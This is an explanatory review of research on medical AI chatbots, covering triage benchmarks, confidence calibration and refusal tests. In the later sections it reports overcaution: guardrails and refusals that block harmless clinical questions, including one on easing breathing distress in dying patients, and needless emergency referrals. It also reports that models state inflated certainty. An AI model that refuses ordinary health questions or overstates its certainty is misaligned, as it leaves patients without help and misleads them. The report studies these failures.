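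Scoring the most urgent part of a reply would be too generous, because a model could avoid ever being scored as missing an emergency by adding "go to the emergency department if you get worse" to every reply. The fairest score would depend on where the patient ends up, but that requires the patient's answers to the model's questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing those answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before it gives its final advice. This would matter for most replies, since 60% of the 720 free-text replies depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question.

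Even then, patients may miss part of the reply, as many users did in the Oxford trial. Someone who remembers only "see a doctor today" may not check for ketones.

Physicians may also disagree about the right triage level. A physician on the Macquarie team, who didn't know how the graders had scored the answers, rated 20 of 23 sampled answers clinically safe and didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. This was only one physician rating a small sample, and the three physicians in the original study agreed closely with each other. But if the Macquarie physician is right about the asthma patient, 28 of the 33 misses should not count as misses.

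The replication can't show how much of the difference between formats comes from scoring. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so their advice may have changed too.

### The original researchers' defence

The peer review file for the ChatGPT Health study shows that reviewers raised several of these objections before publication. When one reviewer asked for open-ended answers, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed letters make scoring reproducible and leave less room for interpretation afterwards. The replication supports this, since its two graders disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers in the patient's voice. Ramaswamy and colleagues also accepted that forced letters may suppress hedged advice, and said that they had tried no other wording of the prompt.

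The same reviewer objected that there were only four emergency vignettes. The researchers agreed that the sample was small but argued that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. They think the model recognises classic emergencies but struggles when the danger depends on how an illness is progressing. That is plausible, but two scenarios aren't enough to establish it.

They also say their error rates are probably a lower bound, because real patients give less complete and less organised information. Their emergency results don't support this. ChatGPT Health missed 56% of emergencies with data and 47% without, though the difference could be chance. Real patients can also answer questions, but the prompt ruled this out.

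OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the Macquarie replication.

A study with more emergencies found far fewer misses, even though the chatbots had to answer with a letter. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases, 28 of them emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged the emergencies in 5.5% of responses (23 of 415; 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Of all their errors, 97% were too urgent, and they chose the right level for only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Each message contained every relevant fact, which made the task easier than it would be with most real users, but the results still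 suggest that current chatbots over-triage more often than they under-triage, and that the 52% is not typical.

### How MedSafe-Dx weighs the two errors

Combining the two errors in one score requires deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark released in October by Cortico Health Technologies, makes this weighting explicit. It has 900 synthetic patients, 640 with a serious problem and 260 without. The model receives a summary of each patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, as a family doctor might. It lists up to five diagnoses and can flag one as concerning, which counts as escalating the case.

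A missed serious case costs 7 points. Flagging a serious case but naming the wrong danger costs 1, and so does a false alarm. Serious and benign cases count equally in the total, whatever their numbers:

cost = 7 × % missed + % wrong danger + % false alarms

Cortico sets the zero of its scale at a policy of flagging every patient for a possible heart attack. This policy misses nobody, but it names the wrong danger in 74.4% of serious cases and raises a false alarm in every benign one, so it costs 174.4:

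score = 100 × (174.4 − cost) / 174.4

A perfect model scores 100. Claude Opus 5.5 has a penalty of 7 × 1.9 + 5.3 + 27.7 = 46.3, which gives it a score of 73.5. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, scores −116.6 because it misses about half of the serious cases.

A score above zero doesn't mean that a model is safe. A simple statistical program that uses patterns in the data set but no medical knowledge scores 12.8, even though it misses 21.7% of serious cases. A policy of flagging everybody misses none but scores zero, largely because of the penalty for naming the wrong danger. If it always named the right danger, it would score 42.7.

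### Improvements and exchanges

The table compares four models. The last column is recalculated with a miss costing 5 points instead of 7.

| Model | Missed (%) | Wrong danger (%) | False alarms (%) | Score at 7 to 1 | Score at 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 27.7 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 40.4 | 60.9 | 63.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.0 | 10.9 | 26.1 | 58.7 | 64.4 |
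| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.7 | 16.9 | 19.9 | 37.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 misses about as many serious cases as GPT-5.2 but raises almost a third fewer false alarms, so it performs better regardless of the weight given to misses.

GPT-5.2 misses fewer serious cases than Kimi K3 but raises more false alarms. GPT-5.2 ranks higher when a missed serious case counts seven times as much as a false alarm, but Kimi K3 ranks higher when a miss counts five times as much, and the order switches at about 5.7. Their scores are close enough that either ranking could be due to chance, but the example shows that a modest change in the weighting can reverse the order of two models.

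Claude Haiku 4.5 has the fewest false alarms of the four models and by far the most misses. Some of its gap in misses with Claude Opus 5.5 must come from a higher threshold for flagging patients. We can roughly estimate how much by assuming that each model gives every patient a level of suspicion, and that these levels follow bell curves of equal width for serious and benign patients. Lowering Haiku's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as Opus would then cut its misses from 15% to about 8%. Opus misses 1.9%, so about half of the gap comes from Haiku's higher threshold and the rest from Opus being better at telling serious patients from benign ones. By the same estimate, Haiku would miss about 4% at GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate, against GPT-5.2's actual 2.0%, so the threshold explains most of the difference between those two.

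*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, also found differences between models that a threshold can't explain. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 4.7% of responses, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. It also had the lowest over-triage rate, at 5.3% compared with 6.7% and 7.3%, though those differences could easily be due to chance.

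The share of patients who are seriously ill matters as much as the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are seriously ill. At the benchmark's rates, Opus would miss about 1 of them and raise 263 false alarms, while Haiku would miss 7 or 8 and raise 161. Compared with Haiku, Opus would raise about 16 extra false alarms for each miss it avoided. If half of the patients were seriously ill, as in MedSafe-Dx's weighting, that number would be below one.

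If a miss counts as much as 7 false alarms, Haiku would be the better choice for that clinic. But few doctors would accept a tool that missed 7 or 8 of 50 seriously ill patients, which suggests that a miss should count for more than that when serious illness is rare. Cortico based the 7 to 1 ratio on the error rates that triage guidance tolerates, about 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage, rather than on measured harm, and calls it provisional. The error rates that services tolerate also depend on how many emergencies they see and how hard it is to do better.

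### How far to trust its labels

Cortico builds clinical software, so it may gain from the benchmark's results, but it publishes its rules, its failed checks and a long list of limitations. One failed check showed that its earlier labels were poor. The first version based each case's label on a fixed severity for the disease, so anaemia counted as benign even in a patient on a blood thinner with black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. Clinicians noticed that many answers marked wrong looked reasonable. An audit then compared the labels of 150 cases with a new reference, which gave a clear answer for 142 of them. The labels differed from the reference in 37 of those 142 cases, and only 57% of the full penalties for missed cases were justified.

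Cortico replaced the labels with rules based on each patient's symptoms. Llama 4 Maverick fell from second in the old ranking to 19th of 20 in the new one, so anyone who used the first version to choose a model could have picked one that now ranks near the bottom.

In the final check on 250 new cases, the new labels agreed with the reference on 96.6% of the cases that both could decide. But AI models wrote the reference. Claude Fable 5.1 (ranked second) and GPT-6 Astra (fourth) reviewed the cases, and Cortico drafted its rules with help from Claude Opus 5.5 (first). Gemini 3.1 Pro had no part in the work, and its score of 68.5 is not significantly below that of Claude Opus 5.5, so there is no sign that taking part gave the other models a large advantage. A check by clinicians is still under way.

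The benchmark probably makes models look safer than they are. Cortico's rules exclude about a quarter of the adult cases in the underlying data because the summary isn't enough to determine the right answer. In the audit, 27.0% of model answers on such cases were unsafe, compared with 14.8% on the cases it kept. The cases also include only one illness per patient and no vital signs or examination findings, and the model can't ask the patient questions.

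Cortico also tested whether a doctor's working diagnosis of a harmless condition would make models less likely to escalate, as a relative's remark might. It gave seven models the same 900 cases with and without such a diagnosis. The diagnosis had no statistically significant effect on any model after correction for multiple tests, although a moderate effect on some models remains possible.

### How triage advice has changed between versions

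*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, the most detailed history of ChatGPT's triage advice, shows the advice becoming less cautious and then more cautious again. The study asked 22 models about 45 real cases that people had described online, ten times per case. The models chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The table counts the 450 answers from each of three models.

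| Model | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 203 | 247 | 0 |
| o4-mini-high | 310 | 96 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 233 | 216 | 1 |

Compared with o4-mini-high, GPT-5.2 gave 43 fewer answers that weren't urgent enough and 120 more that were too urgent, a ratio of nearly three to one. Many of the extra false alarms weren't minor. Only 130 answers concerned self-care cases, so at least 86 of GPT-5.2's 216 over-urgent answers must have sent a non-emergency patient to emergency care. The figure for o4-mini-high was 29. The errors that GPT-5.2 avoided were answers that told patients to look after themselves when they should have seen a doctor. None was a missed emergency, because o4-mini-high got both emergency cases right every time.

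Those two emergency cases are too few to show how any model handles emergencies, and having so few may make less cautious advice look better than it is. The researchers found that taking the least urgent of a model's ten answers raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average, while taking the most urgent lowered it by 6. With more emergencies in the test, taking the least urgent answer could be dangerous.

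Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models seem to have cut false alarms without missing more emergencies. On MedSafe-Dx, GPT-6 Astra raised false alarms in 27.3% of benign cases, down from 40.4% for GPT-5.2, and missed 2.2% of serious cases, about the same as GPT-5.2's 2.0%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed fewer serious cases than Sonnet 4.6 (4.8% against 5.9%) and raised fewer false alarms (30.4% against 34.6%), although the differences are small.

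Newer models were not always better than older ones on Weilnhammer and colleagues' psychiatric cases. The table gives the change in percentage points from an older model to a newer one in the same family.

| Older and newer model | Overall accuracy | Emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| Grok 3, Grok 4 | +6.8 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
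| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −5.4 | +7.1 |

Each model was tested on only 28 emergencies, so a single case changes its emergency recognition rate by 3.6 percentage points. Grok improved in both emergency recognition and overall accuracy, while Claude Sonnet recognised two more emergencies but became less accurate overall. Gemini's 25-point gain in overall accuracy is too large to dismiss, even though Gemini missed one more emergency.

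### What would settle the right balance

Benchmarks can't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency, because that depends on what happens to patients afterwards, which almost nobody has measured. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies of automated triage with real patients in primary care and found four. All four tested rule-based tools, not language models. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17% and over-triage from 8% to 29%, but the studies defined these terms differently, and none measured harm directly.

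A false alarm does little harm if the patient ignores it. In one of the four studies, 60% of the people who received over-cautious advice intended to follow it. In another, 53% of the patients whom the tool sent to emergency care didn't visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. If about half of false alarms lead to a visit, each does on average about half the harm assumed in a benchmark. But people may ignore correct warnings just as often, and they may learn to do so if a chatbot raises too many false alarms.

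To measure the harm from false alarms, researchers would need to follow people who received one, count the visits, tests, bills, lost working time and complications from unnecessary treatment, and estimate how much longer other patients waited. For misses, they would need to know how often a delay led to serious harm. With those figures and the share of users who have an emergency, they could replace the assumed 7 to 1 ratio with a measured one. The ratio would probably differ between places, because an unnecessary trip is a greater burden where the hospital is far away or the patient has to pay.

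The most direct test would randomly assign users of one chatbot to a more or less cautious version of the same model, then compare their health and use of care a month later. Both versions would stay within the range of caution that doctors consider acceptable. Using the same model would separate the effect of caution from that of medical knowledge. If serious harm from delayed care affected 2 in 1,000 users of one version and 1 in 1,000 of the other, the trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is large for a medical trial but a tiny fraction of the people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week.

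## Whether stated confidence matches the chance of being right

A threshold for giving emergency advice, or for declining to answer, works as intended only if the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Researchers measure this confidence in three main ways, which can give very different results for the same model.

### Asking, repeating and looking inside

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. Another is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree, as SaFE-Scale did. A third uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token before it picks one. If every token in an answer had a high probability, the model had few likely alternatives.

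| Measure | What it needs | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | One more question | The number, on request |
| Repeated sampling | Ten or more answers, and a way to group those that mean the same | Nothing, unless the user keeps asking again or the product displays the agreement |
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's internal figures | Nothing in an ordinary chatbot |

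Companies often don't give outsiders the token probabilities of their leading models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues point out in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). These probabilities also depend partly on wording, so a model that has clearly identified a heart attack may still split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers and has usually settled on an answer by the end of that working, as Damani, Puri and colleagues note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The final answer then gets a high probability even if the working was full of doubt.

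*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared the three measures on ten open models, using 1,810 exam questions from eleven medical specialties. For repeated sampling, the researchers asked each model every question ten times, shuffled the options each time and measured how much the answers varied. Repeated sampling worked best overall, even for the smallest model. Asking for a number worked better with large models than with small ones. The table gives some of the results for two reasoning models on the six more common specialties.

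| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-70B: AUROC | ECE | s1.1-32B: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.168 | 0.735 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.686 | 0.097 | 0.773 | 0.128 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.837 | 0.051 | 0.861 | 0.065 |
| Features of the written reasoning | 0.793 | 0.014 | 0.769 | 0.039 |

The last row is a method proposed by Testoni and Calixto that needs less computation. It counts the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the model's working, then predicts from these whether the answer is right. Its ECE is very low partly because the researchers fitted the prediction to 40% of the questions, using the known right answers, and didn't do this for the other methods. The link between the cues and correctness also differs between models. More uses of "Wait" went with wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1-70B but with right ones in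 s1.1-32B, so the word isn't a general sign of doubt.

Repeated sampling takes ten times as much computing per question. A hospital might accept that for a difficult case, but it is a lot for a free chatbot. The stated number is therefore the only one of the three that an ordinary user can get from a single conversation.

### Six models and 2,000 questions

Boie and colleagues, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, asked six commercial models for that number on 2,000 MedMCQA questions each.

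| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. If its whole calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence must have been about 99.8% (90.4% accuracy plus 9.4 points of calibration error). Readers can't use a confidence score that is nearly always close to 100% to find the one answer in ten that is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5 is too small to mean much.

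The ECE values are probably a little too high for all six models. Boie and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each specialty, from 100 answers each, and averaged the results. With so few answers, chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would get an ECE of about 0.02 if all its answers fell into one bin, and about 0.04 if they were spread over four.

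Calibration varied more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 in skin disease to 0.141 in social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. The models were also most accurate in skin disease and least accurate in social and preventive medicine. This would be expected if models report much the same confidence whatever the question, because the calibration error then grows as the questions get harder. A doctor who has learned to trust a model's "95%" in dermatology would be wrong to trust it as much in public health.

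Other research supports this explanation. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three small reasoning models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems, and often stated high confidence in wrong answers.

### Newer models and harder cases

*ConfidenceBench* covers somewhat newer models, though its questions aren't medical. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions on subjects such as spatial reasoning and the exact words in well-known books, including 50 that can't be answered without having been in a particular place. Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst, at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was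 underconfident on all four kinds of question, so language models aren't always overconfident.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration diverge, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. But it tied for the best Brier score to three decimal places. They also stress that five models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. That isn't necessarily a sign of bad calibration. The model in the earlier example that always stated 60% was perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score was 0.24.

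A model can be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident in some kinds of case. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was mildly underconfident overall. In most test conditions it was right every time and stated 75% to 85% confidence. But in cases with moderate signs of Alzheimer's disease and conflicting signs of depression, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials, while its confidence averaged 72.8%. Nine trials is a very small sample, but doctors would most want a warning in this kind of case.

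Confidence ratings may be even less reliable for explanations written for patients. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their certainty about explanations of radiology findings. The ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.124. Of GPT-4o mini's explanations, 16% were both wrong and given with high confidence.

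### When every repeat makes the same mistake

Repeated sampling fails if something in the question leads the model to the same wrong answer each time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions written to produce this effect, each with a familiar cue that points to the wrong answer. In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a possible brain bleed, but this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. In another, the model has to notice that blood pressure can't be measured on the forehead.

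The best models, which date from early 2025 or before, got about half of the questions right (52% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48% for OpenAI's o1), while five physicians averaged 66%. The researchers ran each question 15 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. By this measure, even the best models were overconfident, and smaller ones were more so.

Part of that overconfidence comes from the method. The researchers turned off the models' randomness where they could and changed only the patient's age in each question, by up to ten days. Almost any model would repeat its answers under those conditions. Still, agreement between answers was a poor guide to whether they were correct. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight.

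The researchers accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. The test is best read as showing how agreement can mislead. Agreement also misleads on ordinary radiology questions, as the dangerous overconfidence measured by SaFE-Scale shows. Newer models may do much better on mARC-QA itself.

### Confidence in words

Patients and doctors mostly judge a chatbot's confidence from words such as "should" and "may", which can mislead even when the medical content is right.

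Clinical guidelines express doubt by grading recommendations as strong or weak. A strong recommendation applies to nearly everyone in the situation described, while a weak one leaves room for the patient's preferences or reflects thin evidence, and is deliberately worded cautiously. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 preserves this difference. They took 59 statements from four European guidelines on colorectal disease, wrote a short case for each and asked the model for the most appropriate management. Three specialists then judged whether each answer agreed with the guideline and whether its wording matched the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

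| Statements | Content agreed with guideline | Wording matched |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| 44 strong recommendations | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| 15 weak recommendations | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| 41 with high or moderate-quality evidence | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| 18 with low-quality evidence | 88.9% | 44.4% |

GPT-5.2 reported weak recommendations as accurately as strong ones but usually made them sound too firm. The researchers call this certainty inflation. A benchmark that checked only the content would give the model over 90% and miss the problem. (The counts behind the wording column don't quite add up between subgroups, but they are out by only one.)

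The researchers then asked for the same advice with an added instruction to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word the answer accordingly. The share of answers with suitable wording rose from 74.6% to 94.9% (56 of 59). The number of answers that agreed with the guidelines also rose slightly, from 54 to 57, which could be chance.

Some improvement was to be expected, because the instruction described exactly what the specialists would score. But only three answers still had unsuitable wording, so at least 41 of the 44 strong recommendations must have kept a suitably firm tone, and the model can't have improved by hedging everything. GPT-5.2 could evidently distinguish weak recommendations from strong ones, but its wording didn't reflect the difference by default. This fault is therefore much easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. A patient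 is unlikely to write such an instruction, but a developer could build it into the product.

The study is small, with one answer per prompt, and the specialists knew how strong each recommendation was when they judged the wording. It also measures something different from the numerical studies. A model can rightly state 99% confidence that a guideline weakly recommends a colonoscopy after three years, even though the benefit to the patient is doubtful. A single confidence score can't express both, so a good answer needs to say that the benefit is uncertain even when there is little doubt about what the guideline recommends.

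### Do better-calibrated models lose accuracy?

The comparisons between models don't show a conflict between accuracy and calibration, since the more accurate models did not tend to be worse calibrated. Among the six models in the Charité study, the correlation between accuracy and ECE is −0.58, so the more accurate models had somewhat smaller calibration errors, though with only six models that could be chance. For the ten models that Testoni and Calixto tested, the correlation is close to zero, at about −0.13, in a run for which they published all the figures.

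Higher accuracy doesn't always come with better calibration. On children's medicine, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right about 89% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports two models with almost the same accuracy, 95.7% and 95.0%, but ECE values of 0.123 and 0.039. The first model was wrong only 4.3% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.043 of its ECE, and the rest must come from underconfidence. Its users would waste time checking right answers, which is much less dangerous than trusting wrong ones.

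*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reports that training a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer raises its accuracy but also inflates its confidence. Training on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect. When Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on mathematics in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, its accuracy rose, but its average confidence, read from token probabilities, also climbed from about 88% to over 98%, and it became more overconfident. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model gains nothing by keeping any probability on alternatives. Training can therefore raise accuracy while worsening calibration, but restoring calibration doesn't necessarily lower accuracy.

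### Rewarding honest numbers

Developers can add the stated confidence to the reward. Damani and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the confidence, as in the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A model might seem able to exploit this by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with 0% confidence, to avoid any penalty. But that earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best q is p itself, and the average reward is then

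p − p(1 − p) = p².

This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the rule rewards accuracy and honesty together.

Not every scoring rule has this property. Suppose the reward instead added the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with an even chance of being right, given at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward but avoids this problem by having the model answer first and then rewarding only its confidence, so the model has no direct incentive to change its answer.

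Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained models that answer questions about medical images. They blacked out the image in some questions so that the models' confidence would fall when the evidence was missing, and added a training term to keep the answers close to the original model's. The table gives results from these studies.

| Study and test | Accuracy before and after (%) | ECE before and after |
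|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, MedQA | 50.7, 51.6 | 0.448, 0.115 |
| Senoglu and colleagues, three medical image tests | 46.6, 50.1 | 0.416, 0.155 |
| Damani and colleagues, general questions | 63.0, 62.1 | 0.37, 0.03 |
| Ma and colleagues, Damani's method on mathematics | 57.4, 56.5 | 0.372, 0.139 |
| Ma and colleagues, own method on mathematics | 57.4, 60.8 | 0.372, 0.128 |

"Before" refers to the original model in the first two rows and to a model trained for accuracy, with no reward for calibration, in the others. The calibration error fell by well over half in every row, and accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point.

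Ma and colleagues nevertheless argue that accuracy and calibration conflict. They prove that, for an overconfident model, the changes that most improve one work against those that most improve the other. Their main example is AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, on which Damani's method lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%. But the same method raised accuracy on three of their five tests, and its average loss was only 0.9 points compared with an accuracy-trained model that also had to state its confidence. Without that requirement, the accuracy-trained model averaged 60.4%, which makes the loss 3.9 points. Their own method, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately, averaged 60.8%, so the conflict was avoidable even in their experiments.

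The MedQA result is encouraging because the model was trained only on trivia and the improvement still carried over to medicine. But its AUROC on MedQA rose only from 0.51 to 0.66, so its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones rather poorly. On the hardest of the image tests, Senoglu and colleagues cut ECE from 0.656 to 0.184 because the trained model stated low confidence on a test where it was usually wrong. The AUROC stayed at about 0.51, so the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

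Some methods seem to improve calibration but lower accuracy slightly. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) adds a step that checks whether the reasoning behind each answer is consistent, without changing the model itself. On 250 MedMCQA questions, this cut ECE by 59% but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, because consistent but mistaken reasoning sometimes outweighed a correct majority. The loss is seven questions, so it could be chance. *CARE* (2026) reports that its training gave both the best accuracy and the best calibration on medical image questions, where earlier models had usually been good at only one.

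Training for calibration appears to reduce accuracy little or not at all if the reward is well designed. A developer can lose more right answers later by using the model's confidence to decide which answers to withhold, because this removes right answers along with wrong ones, as the abstention studies found.

### What would settle it

The medical training results come from small models that get about half of the questions right. GPT-6.1 Sol gets about 97% of MedQA right, so it could have an ECE close to zero by stating 97% confidence in every answer. Its 40 errors are also too few to measure precisely how well its confidence separates wrong answers from right ones. A test of current models would need harder questions, preferably with free-text answers, and should report AUROC, the Brier score and ECE for each specialty.

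A developer would have to compare two versions of one leading model, trained in the same way except for the reward on confidence, to find out whether calibration training lowers accuracy. If one version was right and the other wrong on 6% of the questions, the test would need about 4,700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 1 percentage point at the usual 5% significance level. Only the developers can run this comparison on their best models, and they already have the internal probabilities that outsiders lack.

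The test should also cover the words a model uses to express confidence, since users read those. Researchers could collect the claims that a model introduces with "probably" or "almost certainly" and have physicians check how often the claims in each group are right. This would be easier if models expressed confidence in each statement separately. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a way to train models to express confidence in each sentence of a radiology report, so that a doctor can see which sentences to check first.

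## Whether refusals, disclaimers and referrals make advice safer

A developer can also try to protect users by having a model refuse some requests, add a disclaimer (a statement of its limits, such as "I'm not a doctor") or refer people to a professional. These are convenient measures of safety because researchers can count them without judging the medical advice, but a model that does all three very often can still give dangerous advice.

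Suppose that a woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen can raise the lithium in her blood to a toxic level. Here are three invented replies:

| Reply | Refusal | Disclaimer | Referral | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with questions about medication." | Yes | No | No | She may take it anyway |
| "I'm not a doctor, but ibuprofen is fine at the normal dose." | No | Yes | No | She takes it |
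| "Don't take ibuprofen, because it can make lithium build up. Ask a pharmacist today which painkiller is safe for you." | No | No | Yes | She avoids it |

The first reply scores better on a test that counts refusals, and the second on one that counts disclaimers. Only the third protects her, mainly because it answers the question correctly.

### Tests made of dangerous requests

Refusal tests mostly use requests that a model shouldn't fulfil, such as how to poison someone without being caught. MedSafetyBench, an early medical example from 2024, tests models on principles of medical safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedHarm, a benchmark that concentrates on details someone could use to hurt a person. Its 1,100 requests are split evenly among ten categories, including covert poisoning, lethal overdoses and drug-assisted sexual assault.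 About 40% of the requests are disguised as professional ones, for example with a claim that the answer is for a toxicology report.

A GPT-5 grader checks each reply for unsafe content. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of the requests, the newer GPT-5.5 to 4.1%, DeepSeek V4 Pro to 7.8% and Grok 4.3 to 8.7%. Some small models with extra medical training did far worse. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of the requests, while UltraMedical, a medical version of it, did so for 61.2%. Another medical version of the same model gave them to only 4.8%, so medical training doesn't have to weaken a model's refusals.

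A model that answered every MedHarm request with "I cannot help" would have an unsafe-reply rate of zero. Li and colleagues partly correct for this by giving a bare refusal only half marks on a second measure, the adequacy of refusals, and by scoring separately whether a reply offers safe guidance. But every request in the benchmark calls for refusal or caution. A real toxicologist might ask some of the same questions, and a refusal that earns full marks on MedHarm would then be a mistake.

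MedHarm also doesn't measure how well a model protects a patient with an ordinary question. *The risks of AI-generated health advice*, a 2026 editorial, describes errors that chatbots made on such questions, such as omitting emergency precautions about miscarriage, recommending that infants drink water, and giving reassurance about heartburn without considering the patient's history. Nobody in these cases asked for anything improper, so a better refusal policy would not have helped. Refusing more could even have added to the harm, since NOHARM found that too much restraint was as unsafe as too little.

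Models also rarely refuse when the danger comes from false information supplied with a question. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), researchers gave models false medical evidence, and another model checked 1,600 of the answers and found no refusals. The false evidence often misled the models.

### Harmless questions that models refuse

Some developers use a guardrail, a separate program that blocks requests it classes as dangerous before they reach the model. Li and colleagues tested four guardrails on their 1,100 dangerous requests and on 1,000 harmless clinical questions. Llama Guard 3 1B blocked 98.6% of the dangerous requests but also 7.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 46.0% of the dangerous requests and 0.2% of the harmless ones.

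Dangerous requests are probably rare among real health questions, so a filter that wrongly blocks 7.4% of harmless questions, as Llama Guard did, would probably block many more harmless questions than dangerous ones. If 1 in 1,000 questions is dangerous, then out of 100,000 questions Llama Guard would block about 99 dangerous ones and 7,400 harmless ones, or 75 harmless questions for each dangerous one. OpenAI's tool would block 46 dangerous questions and about 200 harmless ones. One of the harmless questions that Llama Guard blocked was about which drugs ease breathing distress in dying patients.

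Blocking also removes useful replies to dangerous requests. With Llama Guard in front of Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe replies fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3. That is a large loss if the person asking about an overdose is suicidal and needs to know where to get help.

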